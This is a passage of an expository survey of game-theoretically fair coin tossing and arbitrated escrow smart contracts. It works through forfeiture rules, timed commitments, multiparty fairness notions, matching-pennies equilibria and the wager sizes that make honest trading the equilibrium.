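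A longer deadline makes this attack more expensive, since the attacker has to keep the message out of every block until time runs out. It also lets a losing seller hold up the buyer's money for longer, as he gains nothing by opening promptly. Schwartzbach suggests charging for delay. Each party puts down an additional deposit and gets all of it back by answering before a first time limit. After that, the refund shrinks steadily to zero at the final deadline. With a deposit of 10 and limits of one day and five days, a party who answers after three days gets 5 back. An honest party who is briefly delayed can still get a full refund within the grace period, but a party who is still silent at the final deadline loses the toss as before.

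Much of the theory leaves this problem out. Chung and colleagues treat a blockchain as a notice board on which every honest message appears by the next round, so their fairness proofs apply to the escrow contract only to the extent that this assumption holds.

### Money from outside

Weak fairness also assumes that the parties care only about the toss. Suppose a gambler has bet 1,000 that the buyer will win the dispute. He can offer the seller 250 to withhold his bit, and a seller who has won the toss will prefer 250 to the 200 that the contract would pay him. The buyer then wins for certain, which harms whoever took the other side of the bet but not the buyer.

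A bribe of this kind can only make a party lose. No strategy lets the seller win more often, so an honest buyer keeps at least an even chance whatever outsiders offer the seller. The two parties cannot profit by bribing each other either, because the seller would want more than 200 to give up a win that is worth only 200 to the buyer.

Hubáček and Yeo's *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* (Financial Cryptography 2026) studies two players who lock deposits in a contract. The contract picks a pair of moves at random and announces it. Each player makes a move and then reports whether the other made the move picked for them. The contract destroys a player's deposit if the other reports that they didn't, so each player can threaten the other with "pay me 3 or I will burn your 10".

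The threat is weak on its own because an extortioner who has been paid might still burn the deposit. A second smart contract makes the threat binding. The extortioner locks up, say, 5 under terms that return it only if she keeps her word. But she can't recover the 5 until the victim has decided whether to pay, so the victim can make a binding counter-demand of between 3 and 5. Hubáček and Yeo prove that if the extortioner has no more money than the victim, the victim can always win this exchange and lose nothing.

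Their protocol is therefore safe exactly when every pair of moves it might announce gives the two players equal payoffs. In their version of the game of chicken, both players get 6 if both give way, and if only one does, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. A contract that always advises both to give way is safe, but one that tosses a coin to decide who gives way is unsafe, because the winner ends up with more money and can outlast the loser. The safety proof also assumes that players have identities a court could trace, that a court exists, and that neither player brings money beyond the deposit. The first two assumptions fail for strangers who trade under pseudonyms.

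Any coin toss with 200 at stake pays the parties unequally, so this proof cannot cover the escrow contract. The forfeiture rule gives a different kind of protection by leaving the loser very little to threaten with. If a seller says "pay me 50 or I won't open" and the buyer refuses, she gets 200 at the deadline, so he can only delay her payment.

### When no outcome counts as losing

A forfeiture rule needs an outcome that the party refusing to reveal its bit would dislike. A dispute has such an outcome, but if the same random bit also settles a lottery, assigns a job and decides a hundred private bets, nobody can say in advance which value would punish a given participant.

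The usual substitute is a fine for not revealing. Suppose a participant stands to win 10,000 elsewhere if a bit comes out as 1, and a fresh coin replaces the bit if she doesn't reveal. If she can tell the bit will be 0, staying silent gives her an even chance of winning the 10,000, which is worth 5,000 on average, so the fine must exceed 5,000 to deter her. Setting that fine requires information about the 10,000, and the contract has no access to bets made outside it.

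Thyagarajan, Wu and Soni (2024) found that combining several two-sided tosses, each fair in the game-theoretic sense, does not necessarily produce a fair many-sided toss. They had to design separate protocols for many-sided tosses.

### Commitments that open without their owner

With a timed commitment, a party that refuses to reveal its bit cannot keep it hidden permanently. Boneh and Naor, in *Timed Commitments*, define these commitments by two times, t and T. Before time t, nobody but the sender can learn anything useful about the committed value, even with a huge number of computers. If the sender refuses to open the commitment, the receiver can recover the value alone within time T, along with a proof that it is correct.

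The delay comes from repeating the operation in Blum's protocol, squaring modulo a product N of two large primes. The sender picks N and a number g, and squares g over and over. Anyone else who wants the final number has to do all the squarings in order, and extra machines don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

The sender can take a shortcut because she knows the primes. With the toy values N = 7 × 11 = 77 and g = 3, eight squarings modulo 77 give 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16 and 25, so 3²⁵⁶ is 25. The sender can reduce the exponent modulo (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Since 256 leaves a remainder of 16, she computes 3¹⁶ in four squarings and also gets 25. In the real scheme the receiver needs between 2³⁰ and 2⁵⁰ squarings, which Boneh and Naor meant to take hours or days, while the sender needs only a tiny fraction of that. Numbers near the end of the chain hide the committed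 message. The sender also proves at the start, without revealing the message, that the chain is properly built, so the receiver knows that the squarings will recover it.

In the escrow toss, the seller would commit in this way and the buyer would post her bit before t. If the seller then goes silent, the buyer computes his bit herself. The contract checks the proof and takes the XOR as usual, so his silence no longer changes the result.

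This is consistent with Cleve's result because his cheater has to know their own fallback before deciding whether to stop. The buyer's fallback is now the result she would get by forcing the seller's commitment open, and she can't finish that calculation before her own deadline. Earlier work had shown that this kind of delay is necessary, since any fair toss with a dishonest majority yields a delay function, a function that takes a long time to compute even on many machines. *Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions* (Ball, Christ and colleagues, 2026) proves the converse, that a delay function is enough for a fair toss among any number of parties, even if all but one cheat.

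*Timed Commitments Revisited*, by Ambrona, Beunardeau and Toledo, lists unbiased random numbers for blockchains among the uses of timed commitments. Hubáček and Yeo use related puzzles so that neither player can read the other's report before sending their own.

In the escrow contract, forced opening mostly protects an honest seller who has been cut off, and the protection is incomplete. If he has won, the buyer won't want to publish the opening she computes, so he needs a friend or a paid stranger to compute and publish it. A buyer whose bit never arrives gets no help, because there is nothing to force open. Someone also has to run a computer for hours, even though the book is priced at only 100.

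### More than two parties

With three or more players, a coalition can gain when one of its members forfeits. Chung and colleagues consider a roulette game in which each player stakes the same sum and publicly bets on 0 or 1. Suppose Ann and Ben bet on 0, Carl and Dora bet on 1, and Ann and Carl toss for everyone under the forfeiture rule. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, Ann, Ben and Carl have an expected total of 1.5 from an honest toss. If they collude and Carl refuses to reveal his bit, the result is 0 and their total is 2.

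The paper defines several kinds of fairness for such games, all of which amount to Blum's when there are only two players:

- Maximin fairness: an honest player expects no less than in an honest game, even if everyone else colludes against her.
- Cooperative-strategy-proof fairness: no coalition can raise its total expected winnings by cheating.
- Strong Nash fairness: no coalition can cheat in a way that makes every one of its members better off.

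The toss between two representatives always achieves strong Nash fairness. Carl's coalition doesn't violate it, because Carl himself gained nothing by staying silent. The other two kinds of fairness cannot be achieved when each side has at least two players and all but one of the players may collude, even if the colluders can only stop participating.

Cooperative-strategy-proof fairness is still possible when one player bets on 0 and all the others bet on 1. Everyone commits to a bit, the player who bet on 0 opens first, and the result is 0 if any of the others then fails to open. On his own, the player who bet on 0 has to open before learning anything about the others' bits. If he recruits one of the others to withhold a bit, the pair wins exactly one bet whatever the result, so they have no reason to force a 0.

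Wu and colleagues asked in 2022 what happens when the coalition can be a majority but not everyone else, and worked out exactly how large a coalition a cooperative-strategy-proof toss can withstand. If the larger side has n₁ players and the smaller n₀, and n₁ is at least 2.5 times n₀, the limit is n₁ − n₀/2, with the half rounded down. Another formula covers more even splits. For 100 players the two give these limits:

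| Players on the larger side | Players on the smaller side | Largest coalition the toss can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 53 |
| 80 | 20 | 70 |
| 90 | 10 | 85 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |

The protocol assumes oblivious transfer. Maximin fairness is achievable in far fewer cases. If each side has at least two players, no protocol can provide it against a coalition of more than ⌈n/2⌉ of the n players.

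These guarantees rest on Nash equilibrium, which Wu and colleagues note does not rule out empty threats. In the two-party toss, a seller's threat to stay silent after winning is empty because carrying it out would give the buyer 200.

Later work relaxes the assumption that each player wants one publicly known result. Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*, let players attach any value to any outcome. They give one protocol that resists coalitions with a majority of the players and another for coalitions with a majority of the money at stake. Branco, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Distributed Coin Tossing With Private Preferences*, keep the preferences secret. An authority certifies what each player wants and publishes only totals, and if a coalition cheats, the resulting coin lowers its expected winnings. This requires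 a trusted third party, which the escrow contract was meant to avoid.

Weaker fairness doesn't avoid every limit. *Game Theory Does Not Always Help* (Liu-Zhang, Masserova and colleagues, 2026) shows that game-theoretic fairness against opponents with unlimited computing power is as impossible as strong fairness once half the players may collude, except in one special case with four players. Without a shared notice board, it is impossible once a third of the players may collude, even if opponents have only ordinary computers, again with one exception.

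A market with many traders can avoid most of these difficulties by using a separate toss for each dispute. Schwartzbach extends his contract to n traders who buy from and sell to one another, and the contract draws a random bit for every possible dispute. If the buyer and seller in each dispute generate its bit themselves, the two parties to the toss want opposite results, and no third trader can affect it by refusing to reveal.

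## Do the parties have a reason to choose their bits at random?

The toss is fair if at least one party draws its bit uniformly at random, but the contract cannot check that either does. It can check that the seller's opening matches his commitment, but not how he chose the bit. *A Game-theoretic Approach for Provably-Uniform Random Number Generation in Decentralized Networks* (Cai, 2023) therefore distinguishes honest participants, who follow the rules and send their messages on time, from reliable ones, who submit uniformly random numbers. Deadlines and forfeits give the parties a reason to be honest in this sense, but not to be reliable.

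### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. One player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The toss in the escrow contract is the same game, and the buyer wins on a match. She moves second, but she can't see the committed bit. With the price and both wagers at 100, the winner collects 200.

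Suppose the buyer posts a 1 with probability q. A seller who commits to 0 wins whenever she posts a 1, so he collects 200q on average. If he commits to 1, he collects 200(1 − q).

| Buyer posts a 1 | Seller's average if he commits to 0 | Seller's average if he commits to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 100 | 100 |
| 60% of the time | 120 | 80 |
| 90% of the time | 180 | 20 |
| always | 200 | 0 |

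If the buyer draws uniformly, the seller averages 100 with either bit or any mixture of them. Drawing uniformly is therefore only a weak best response for the seller, because committing to 1 every time does just as well. The same holds for the buyer, so uniform draws by both parties are an equilibrium.

Walsh (2023) proves in *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin* that this equilibrium is the only one. Suppose the buyer posts 1 more than half the time. The seller then does strictly better with 0 and always commits to it. But the buyer would then do strictly better by always posting 0, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument with the bits reversed rules out a buyer who favors 0, and a similar argument rules out a seller who favors either bit.

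When the fine for not paying was exactly 100, the buyer's indifference allowed a second equilibrium in which nobody traded. Indifference can't create a second equilibrium in the coin toss, because a party that stops randomizing gives the other a strict reason to react, and that reaction gives the first party a strict reason to change again.

A uniform draw also guarantees a party an even chance whatever the other does, so she doesn't need to predict the other's choice. No other way of choosing guarantees as much. A buyer who posts 1 with probability 60% can do better than even against some sellers, but a seller who commits to 0 holds her expected payoff to 80.

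A party whose bits are predictable can lose a lot. On a public blockchain, as Schwartzbach points out, a buyer can look up a seller's past trades to judge how likely he is to cheat. She can also look up the bits he opened in earlier disputes. If they were all 1s, she can keep the book, report it missing and post a 1. She wins for certain and ends with 150 instead of 50, while the seller loses the book and his wager, 120 in all. A smaller bias can also be exploited. If a buyer posts a 1 in 60% of disputes, a seller who never sent the book can commit to 0, contest her complaint and average 60 − 40 = 20 instead of breaking even.

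### Why no equilibrium with real randomizing is strict

The weakness of the incentive has nothing to do with the size of the stake. Write U(0) and U(1) for a party's average payoff from each bit, given what the other party does. If it picks 1 with probability p, its payoff is

U(p) = p × U(1) + (1 − p) × U(0).

The expected payoff from mixing is an average of U(0) and U(1), so it can't exceed the larger one. If U(1) is larger, the party does better by always picking 1. It is willing to mix only if U(1) = U(0), and then either bit alone does as well as the mixture. The argument works in any game with any number of actions, including rock-paper-scissors. Doubling the wagers makes a party lose more when its opponent predicts its bit, but the party is still indifferent between the bits if its opponent draws uniformly.

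Even a tiny cost of randomizing can remove this equilibrium. Chatterjee, Goharshady and Pourdamghani (2019), in *Probabilistic Smart Contracts*, observe that generating a random input is slightly more expensive than reusing a constant. Suppose the extra cost is 0.01. A party that randomizes could save the 0.01 by always playing whichever bit does at least as well as randomizing. Two fixed bits are not an equilibrium either, because the loser would want to switch. Strictly speaking, the toss then has no equilibrium. The practical effect is small, because a party facing a uniform opponent gains only 0.01 by deviating from uniform play.

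Parties who face many disputes can also use fewer random bits per dispute. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011) assumes that players have ordinary computing power and that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. In a long enough series of n rounds, each player can then use only about n^δ random bits, for any δ above zero, and neither can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating. With δ = ½, each player would need about a thousand random bits for a million rounds, and would stretch them into a sequence that the opponent can't tell from a random one.

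### More than two players

Walsh came to matching pennies through a new organ-matching procedure, which he worked on after a scandal over falsified waiting lists at German transplant centres. The procedure had to be deterministic so that auditors could check it. He therefore proposes that the participants supply the randomness by playing a game. In the general version, n players each pick a whole number from 0 to m − 1, the result is the sum modulo m, and each player wants a different result.

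The equilibrium is no longer unique in this larger game. If any two players pick uniformly, the result is an equilibrium even if everyone else always submits 0, because one uniform player remains after any single deviation. Walsh also gives an equilibrium in which nobody picks uniformly. With four players and m = 4, two players pick 0 or 1 with equal probability and the other two pick 0 or 2 with equal probability. One player from each pair is enough to make the sum uniform, so no single player can change the odds. Walsh thinks such equilibria would take a lot of coordination.

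The 2026 paper *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* describes a platform on which every lottery player contributes a share of the randomness. According to the paper, manipulation is possible only if all the players collude. These players have money at stake in the draw, but contributors to services that sell random numbers to other programs may not care about the result, and then they have no reason to keep their shares unpredictable.

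### Paying strangers for random bits

Chatterjee and colleagues designed their contract for a service that sells random numbers. They criticize earlier contracts, including RANDAO, for paying everyone who commits and reveals correctly. A contributor who submits 0 every time earns as much as one who draws at random, so buyers have to rely on someone choosing at random out of goodwill. In the new design, contributors play matching pennies against one another for shares of the fee.

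A client requests a bit and pays a fee φ. Anyone may join by committing to a bit and putting down a deposit that covers the client's estimated loss from a manipulated bit. The result is the XOR of the revealed bits. If someone fails to reveal their bit, the client gets their deposit.

The contract numbers the contributors. Even-numbered ones play 0 or 2 and odd-numbered ones play 1 or 3, where the lower number stands for the bit 0 and the higher for the bit 1. Each even player meets each odd player in a small game in which a number beats the one just below it and 0 beats 3. In terms of bits, the odd player wins if the bits match and the even player wins if they differ. A win counts 1 and a loss −1, and a player's score u is the sum. If n contributors reveal their bits, each receives

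r = (φ/n) × (1 + u/n).

The scores add up to zero, so the rewards add up to the fee. With a fee of 120 and four contributors, the rewards for some choices of bits are:

| Bits of players 1, 2, 3, 4 | Rewards of players 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 45, 15, 45, 15 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 30, 45, 30, 15 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 45, 30, 15, 30 |

If everyone submits 0, player 2 can triple her reward by switching to 1.

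Several accounts may belong to one person, so Chatterjee and colleagues look for a quasi-strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can raise its total payoff by changing strategy together. This is the counterpart of cooperative-strategy-proof fairness. They prove that uniform play by everyone is the only quasi-strong equilibrium. If outsiders play uniformly, every game between a group member and an outsider averages zero, and games inside the group only move points between its members, so the group's expected total is zero whatever it does. The equilibrium is unique because if one player favors a bit, all the others can jointly exploit her, and she would then want to change.

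The proof also shows that the equilibrium is not strict, because a group that stops choosing its bits uniformly at random still gets zero. A group that includes every contributor always collects the whole fee, so it can fix the result without losing money within the game. The contract relies on open registration to prevent this by bringing in an outsider.

Uniqueness also depends on the threat of collusion. In the example with four contributors, suppose they always submit 0, 0, 1 and 1. Each earns 30 and would still earn 30 by switching bits alone, so this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium with no randomness, and the XOR is always 0. It fails only if players can cooperate. If player 4 switches to 0, her own reward stays at 30 but player 1's rises to 45, so the two have a reason to agree on the switch.

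*Game-Theoretic Randomness for Blockchain Games*, also from 2019, uses bets instead. In its games, a miner can withhold a block he has produced if its random value does not suit him, and players can bet against this. Without bets, a miner who cared only about profit would force the event he wanted every time. With large enough bets, the result is close to fair in every equilibrium, though they work least well for rare events.

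### Later designs and what they assume about collusion

Cai and Goharshady (2023), in *Game-theoretic Randomness for Proof-of-Stake*, removed the dependence on collusion by giving each player a single opponent. They wanted to supply random numbers to blockchains that use a lottery weighted by holdings to choose who adds the next block. In each pair, both players pick a number from 0 to m − 1. The first player wins if the numbers are equal and loses if the second player's number is one higher (counting 0 as one above m − 1). Otherwise, neither scores.

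If the second player picks k with probability p_k, the first player averages p_k − p_(k+1) by playing k. These differences add up to zero around the circle, so unless they are all zero, at least one is positive and the first player can profit by playing that k. The same is true with the roles reversed, and since one player's gain is the other's loss, they can't both profit. Uniform play is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even if nobody colludes, and no alliance can raise its total by deviating from it. Two allies who happen to face each other still lose nothing by submitting constants.

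When m is large, most pairs would score nothing, so Cai and Goharshady also widen the winning and losing ranges. In their example with m = 8, six of the eight possible differences produce a winner.

They also warn against building a long number out of parallel one-bit games. A player could draw one random bit and copy it into every position. Each one-bit game would still be in equilibrium, but if both players did this, an eight-bit result would always be 0 or 255. The warning applies to Chatterjee and colleagues' suggestion of running 32 parallel games to get a 32-bit number.

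Cai and Goharshady offer two ways to keep a player from spoiling the result by refusing to reveal a number. One uses a delay function to recover missing numbers and needs only one honest participant. The other splits each number into shares among the participants and needs an honest majority, because a large enough group could combine its shares early and read everyone's number. Both assume that at least one player responds rationally to the payments.

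Two 2024 papers from the same group returned to paying contributors equally. *Gas-Efficient Decentralized Random Beacons* (Abidha, Barakbayeva et al., 2024) cuts transaction fees by having contributors send their numbers to a dealer instead of the blockchain. Contributors can challenge the dealer if a number is missing or altered. The result is secure even if all but one of the participants collude with the dealer, but the protocol assumes the remaining participant is honest and does not reward contributors for choosing their numbers at random.

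*SRNG* (Barakbayeva, Cai and Goharshady, 2024) makes the same assumption for a casino that needs a number to stay secret for a day. In the simpler of its two protocols, contributors encrypt their numbers to the casino, and the result is the sum of a delay function's outputs on those numbers. A casino that secretly controls one of two contributors can copy the other's number, which makes the sum always even. The other protocol adds commitments to prevent this.

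In *Research*, Cai summarizes a 2025 manuscript about blockchains that use one random output for many future turns. Because participants can see those turns in advance, strategic block production is profitable with much smaller shares of the currency than earlier models implied. It requires no coalition, and the profit comes from outside the game that produces the random number.

*Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* (Barakbayeva and colleagues, 2025) removes the draw from the players' control. In a correlated equilibrium, a random signal picks a move for each of two players, each player learns only their own move, and both do best by following it. The paper's two cryptographic protocols replace the trusted sender of the signal. Because there are only two players, a coalition of both would have no other player to cheat.

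Obeying such a signal can be strictly better than ignoring it. For example, a driver who sees a red light wants to stop if the other driver has a green one. But in matching pennies, a party told to pick 1 does just as well with 0, because the other party's bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

### The stake in a dispute

The buyer and seller of the book don't need a reward formula, because their toss is already a game of matching pennies for 200. If one party can correctly guess the other's bit with probability g, the party whose bit is guessed loses an average of 200(g − ½) compared with a fair toss. This loss is 2 when g is 51% and 100 when the guess is certain to be right.

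The loss arises only if the other party can guess the bit. In a first trade under a new pseudonym, there are no earlier bits to study, and a seller who always commits to 1 may lose nothing. Walsh cites an experiment in which people playing competitively produced sequences that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from a computer's. Still, drawing the bit by computer takes little effort and works even if the opponent guesses well. Each party therefore has a good reason to randomize as a precaution, though it would lose nothing by using a fixed bit against an opponent who randomizes.

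## How does the escrow contract make honesty pay when the arbiter weighs evidence?

In a coin toss, a seller who mailed the book has the same chance of winning as one who kept it. An arbiter who reads tracking records and messages gives the honest seller better odds. Schwartzbach's contract makes both parties bet money on the ruling, so that only an honest party wants to take the bet.

### The moves

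Once both parties have signed, the trade goes as follows:

1. The buyer pays the price x into the contract.
2. The seller sends the book or keeps it.
3. The buyer accepts or disputes. If she accepts, the contract pays x to the seller and ends. To dispute, she must add a wager λ.
4. The seller forfeits or counters. If he forfeits, the contract returns x + λ to the buyer. To counter, he must add a wager λ of his own.
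5. Both parties submit evidence and the arbiter rules. The contract pays x + λ to the winner, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

A buyer who lets her deadline pass accepts by default, and a seller who ignores a dispute forfeits. If all goes well, nobody posts a wager and the arbiter does no work.

Working contracts use the same sequence. In *Implementing an Arbitrable*, a tutorial for the Ethereum arbitration standard ERC-792, a payer who wants her money back deposits the arbitrator's fee. The payee loses by default unless he deposits the fee as well, and the winner gets the fee back. The main difference is that the stake in the tutorial is only the fee.

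### Six ways the trade can end

The payoffs depend on the arbiter's error rate γ. Nobody knows γ exactly, so each party states the highest rate it thinks possible and the contract uses the larger of the two.

The last two columns give the payoffs for the book (x = 100, y = 150, x' = 20) with wagers of 100 and an arbiter that errs one time in ten.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's reply | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Buyer, example | Seller, example |
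|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sends | accepts | | y − x | x − x' | 50 | 80 |
| sends | disputes | forfeits | y | −x' | 150 | −20 |
| sends | disputes | counters | y − (x + λ)(1 − γ) | x(1 − γ) − λγ − x' | −30 | 60 |
| keeps | accepts | | −x | x | −100 | 100 |
| keeps | disputes | forfeits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| keeps | disputes | counters | −(x + λ)γ | xγ − λ(1 − γ) | −20 | −80 |

In the third row, the buyer has the book and disputes anyway. Nine times in ten she loses the ruling and her 200 but keeps a book worth 150 to her, so she ends at −50. One time in ten she gets her 200 back and ends at 150, which makes her average −30.

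Schwartzbach's game tree gives this buyer a different payoff, yγ − (x + λ)(1 − γ), which comes to −165. That expression includes the book's value only if she wins. But she keeps the book whatever the arbiter decides, so the correct payoff is higher by y(1 − γ), or 135 here. The paper does not make this correction. Its main results still hold when the tree is solved with the corrected payoff, but the buyer is much closer to cheating, because a false complaint leaves her 80 worse off than accepting, rather than 215.

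The paper's text also gives x + λ as the loss for a seller who loses the ruling. The correct loss is λ, as in the tree, because the 100 in escrow was never his.

### Working back from the ruling

The last decision belongs to a seller facing a dispute. Suppose he sent the book. It is gone whether he forfeits or counters, so x' drops out of the comparison. Countering is a bet in which he wins x with probability 1 − γ and loses λ with probability γ. He prefers it to forfeiting if

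x(1 − γ) − λγ > 0, or λ < x(1 − γ)/γ.

A seller who kept the book faces the same bet with the odds reversed. He wins x with probability γ and loses λ with probability 1 − γ, so he prefers to forfeit if

xγ − λ(1 − γ) < 0, or λ > xγ/(1 − γ).

The buyer can predict the seller's reply in each case. If she has the book, she expects him to counter, so she accepts if y − x exceeds y − (x + λ)(1 − γ). This simplifies to λ > xγ/(1 − γ), the same condition that makes a cheating seller forfeit. If she has no book, she expects him to forfeit, so she disputes, since that gives her 0 and accepting gives her −x. The seller, who moves first, therefore expects x − x' from sending the book and 0 from keeping it, so he sends it.

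Honest play is the only subgame perfect equilibrium when λ lies strictly inside the window

xγ/(1 − γ) < λ < x(1 − γ)/γ.

The window contains a value only if γ² < (1 − γ)², so γ must be below ½. With the published payoff, the buyer's condition would have been λ > xγ/(1 − γ) − y, which the seller's condition already covers, so the correction does not change the window. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) use the corrected expression in a proof in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* and reach the same lower limit.

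A seller is indifferent between countering and forfeiting when the chance of winning is λ/(x + λ). A wager is inside the window, and so works, if this threshold falls between γ, a cheating seller's chance of winning, and 1 − γ, an honest seller's. With λ = x, the threshold is one half.

A small stake, such as one that just covers the arbiter's fee, deters cheating only if the arbiter almost never errs. *Accord* (2026), which describes a jury system for the Solana blockchain, gives an example in which a freelancer and a client dispute 2,000 USDC (a digital currency that tracks the dollar) and three jurors share a fee pot of 15 USDC. If the contract asked each side to stake only those 15 USDC, a freelancer who had delivered nothing would contest the claim whenever his chance of fooling the jury was above 15/2,015, or about 0.7%.

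### Why the wager should equal the price

Some wagers within the window leave more room for error than others. For an arbiter with γ = 0.3, the table below shows how much an honest seller gains by countering a false complaint, compared with forfeiting, and how much a cheating seller loses by countering a true one.

| Wager | Honest seller's gain from countering | Cheating seller's loss from countering |
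|---|---|---|
| 40 | 58 | −2 |
| 50 | 55 | 5 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 200 | 10 | 110 |
| 250 | −5 | 145 |

At 40, the cheating seller gains 2 on average by contesting. A buyer who has the book also gains 2 on average by disputing, since accepting gives her 50 and disputing gives her 150 − 140 × 0.7 = 52. The seller would still send the book, but the buyer would claim that it never came.

A wager of 250 deters the honest seller rather than the dishonest buyer. If an honest seller counters a dispute, he ends at −25 on average, and if he forfeits, he ends at −20, so he forfeits. A buyer who has received the book can therefore dispute and keep it for nothing. The seller foresees this and never sends the book.

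Raising λ by 1 costs the honest seller γ and makes cheating dearer by 1 − γ. The smaller of the two incentives is largest where they are equal:

x(1 − γ) − λγ = λ(1 − γ) − xγ,

which gives λ = x. Both sides are then x(1 − 2γ). A buyer with the book also loses exactly this much by disputing, since λ(1 − γ) − xγ is her loss too. This is the main theorem in Schwartzbach's paper: with λ = x and γ below ½, the contract has strong security with margin x(1 − 2γ).

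| Error rate γ | Smallest wager | Largest wager | Margin at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 900 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 42.9 | 233.3 | 40 |
| 0.45 | 81.8 | 122.2 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 96.1 | 104.1 | 2 |

A wager equal to the price lies in the window for every γ below ½, so the parties need to agree only that the arbiter does better than a coin toss, not on how accurate it is. If they overestimate its accuracy, the margin shrinks but honest play remains the equilibrium. The price is also already in the contract, whereas the other two values, y and x', are private.

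Schwartzbach also proves that strong security makes honest play evolutionarily stable. If a few cheaters join a population of honest traders, they earn less than the others, so cheating does not tend to spread.

### The seller's first move

The seller's decision to send the book also limits the margin. He gets x − x' if he sends it and 0 if he keeps it, so the margin cannot exceed x − x'. In the example this limit is 80, which equals x(1 − 2γ) at γ = 0.1. A better arbiter would not raise the margin, because even at γ = 0, where the formula gives 100, the seller loses only 80 by keeping the book. If he valued the book at 60, the margin would be at most 40 with any arbiter.

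Schwartzbach's proof instead requires y − x to be at least the margin, which would cap the margin at 50 in the example. The tree does not need this condition. A buyer who has the book and declines to accept enters a dispute with a seller who will counter, which leaves her 80 worse off than accepting, rather than returning her to 0. The 50 matters when she decides whether to sign, but the tree starts after both parties have signed. The paper does not state the condition on x − x' for the margin. Like the buyer's corrected payoff, it comes from checking each move in the tree.

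### Binding threats

Backward induction rules out empty threats, but on a blockchain a party can make a threat binding with a second smart contract. Landis and Schwartzbach study games in which players can commit to such contracts before play starts, and each player's contract can respond to the contracts of players who commit later.

A seller who plans to keep the book can threaten to counter if the buyer disputes. Unless a program binds him to it, the threat is not credible, because countering costs him 80. If a program does bind him, the buyer loses 100 by accepting and (x + λ)γ = 20 on average by disputing, so she disputes anyway. The threat would work only if (x + λ)γ exceeded x, which happens exactly when λ is above x(1 − γ)/γ. The upper end of the window for λ therefore protects an honest buyer from this threat and also gives an honest seller a reason to counter. Landis and Schwartzbach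 prove that the trade ends in the same way whichever party commits first.

An earlier contract for digital goods, designed by Aditya Asgaonkar and Bhaskar Krishnamachari, fails this test. Both parties put down deposits in advance. The seller can bind himself to send the wrong file unless the buyer first binds herself to reject the right one. If the file is worth more to her than the price and the deposit together, she complies and loses her deposit. The attack requires a seller willing to hurt the buyer for no gain. In Schwartzbach's contract, the arbiter may rule against the seller in a false dispute, so he has a reason not to provoke one.

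### Deposits in advance

A contract could instead collect deposits before the seller sends anything. In his paper on general payment schemes, Schwartzbach works out deposits that give the same trade a margin equal to the full price. For a price of 100, an item worth 50 to the seller and an error rate of 0.1, the buyer deposits 225 and the seller about 56. The seller's deposit depends on x', the item's value to the seller, which the contract has no access to. For a book worth 20 to the seller, the deposit would be 22.5, but the buyer is due 25 in compensation whenever the arbiter rules for her, so someone else would have to supply the other 2.5.

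Deposits are costly even when nobody forfeits them. *Optimal Smart Contracts with Costly Verification* (Mamageishvili and Schlegel, 2019) lists the lost opportunity to use the money elsewhere, the interest if the owner borrowed it, and the risk that the blockchain fails. A contract can take only what the parties have already paid in, so threatening a large fine requires a large deposit from everyone, including those who never cheat.

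In one example, a file sale, the contract sometimes asks the seller for proof of sending, even if the buyer has not complained. If the seller gains 20 by withholding the file and the proof costs him 5, the deposits must total at least 45 when the contract checks half of all sales, and at least 205 when it checks a tenth. Fewer checks require a larger reward for proving delivery, and the contract must already hold the money for it.

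The escrow contract avoids most of this cost because the parties post wagers only after a complaint, so an honest trade ties up only the price. The theorem assumes that each party can fund its wager if a dispute arises. But a seller who has mailed the book and not yet received his 100 needs another 100 before the deadline, or he forfeits to a buyer who may be lying.

### Letting the winner take the loser's wager

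Some systems give the loser's stake to the winner. In the example in Reality.eth's *White paper*, people answer a question and back their answers with bonds, and Bob's bond of 2 on a wrong answer goes to Alice, who had given the right one. In the escrow contract, the winner would then receive x + 2λ. An honest seller who counters now bets λ at favorable odds with x on top, so no wager is too large for him. Only the cheat sets a limit. To make him lose at least ε by countering, the contract needs

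(x + λ)γ − λ(1 − γ) ≤ −ε, or λ ≥ (xγ + ε)/(1 − 2γ).

The case of a buyer who has the book gives the same inequality. Schwartzbach concludes that this rule gives strong security with any margin ε, but the seller's first move still limits the margin to x − x', which is 80 in the example. The table shows the wagers needed to match the ordinary contract's margin and to reach 80.

| Error rate γ | Margin with the ordinary rule and λ = 100 | Wager for the same margin if the winner takes all | Wager for a margin of 80 if the winner takes all |
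|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 175 | 275 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 550 | 1,250 |
| 0.49 | 2 | 2,550 | 6,450 |

The rule always requires a larger wager for the same margin, because the prospect of winning the other party's stake makes false disputes more attractive. It has no benefit when the arbiter is good. It provides a large margin when the arbiter is mediocre, but a buyer whose book never arrived must then stake 1,250 to dispute a loss of 100.

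The rule is also more sensitive to mistakes about the arbiter. Suppose the parties assume γ = 0.3 and stake 175, but the true rate is 0.45. A seller who kept the book now gains 275 × 0.45 − 175 × 0.55 = 27.5 on average by countering. Under the ordinary rule with λ = 100, he would lose 10 on average after the same mistake.

Two other problems lie outside the game tree. The arbiter needs another source of pay, since the loser's wager goes to the winner. An honest seller may also welcome false complaints. With γ = 0.3 and wagers of 275, he averages 160 if the buyer disputes a book she has received and only 80 if she accepts it.

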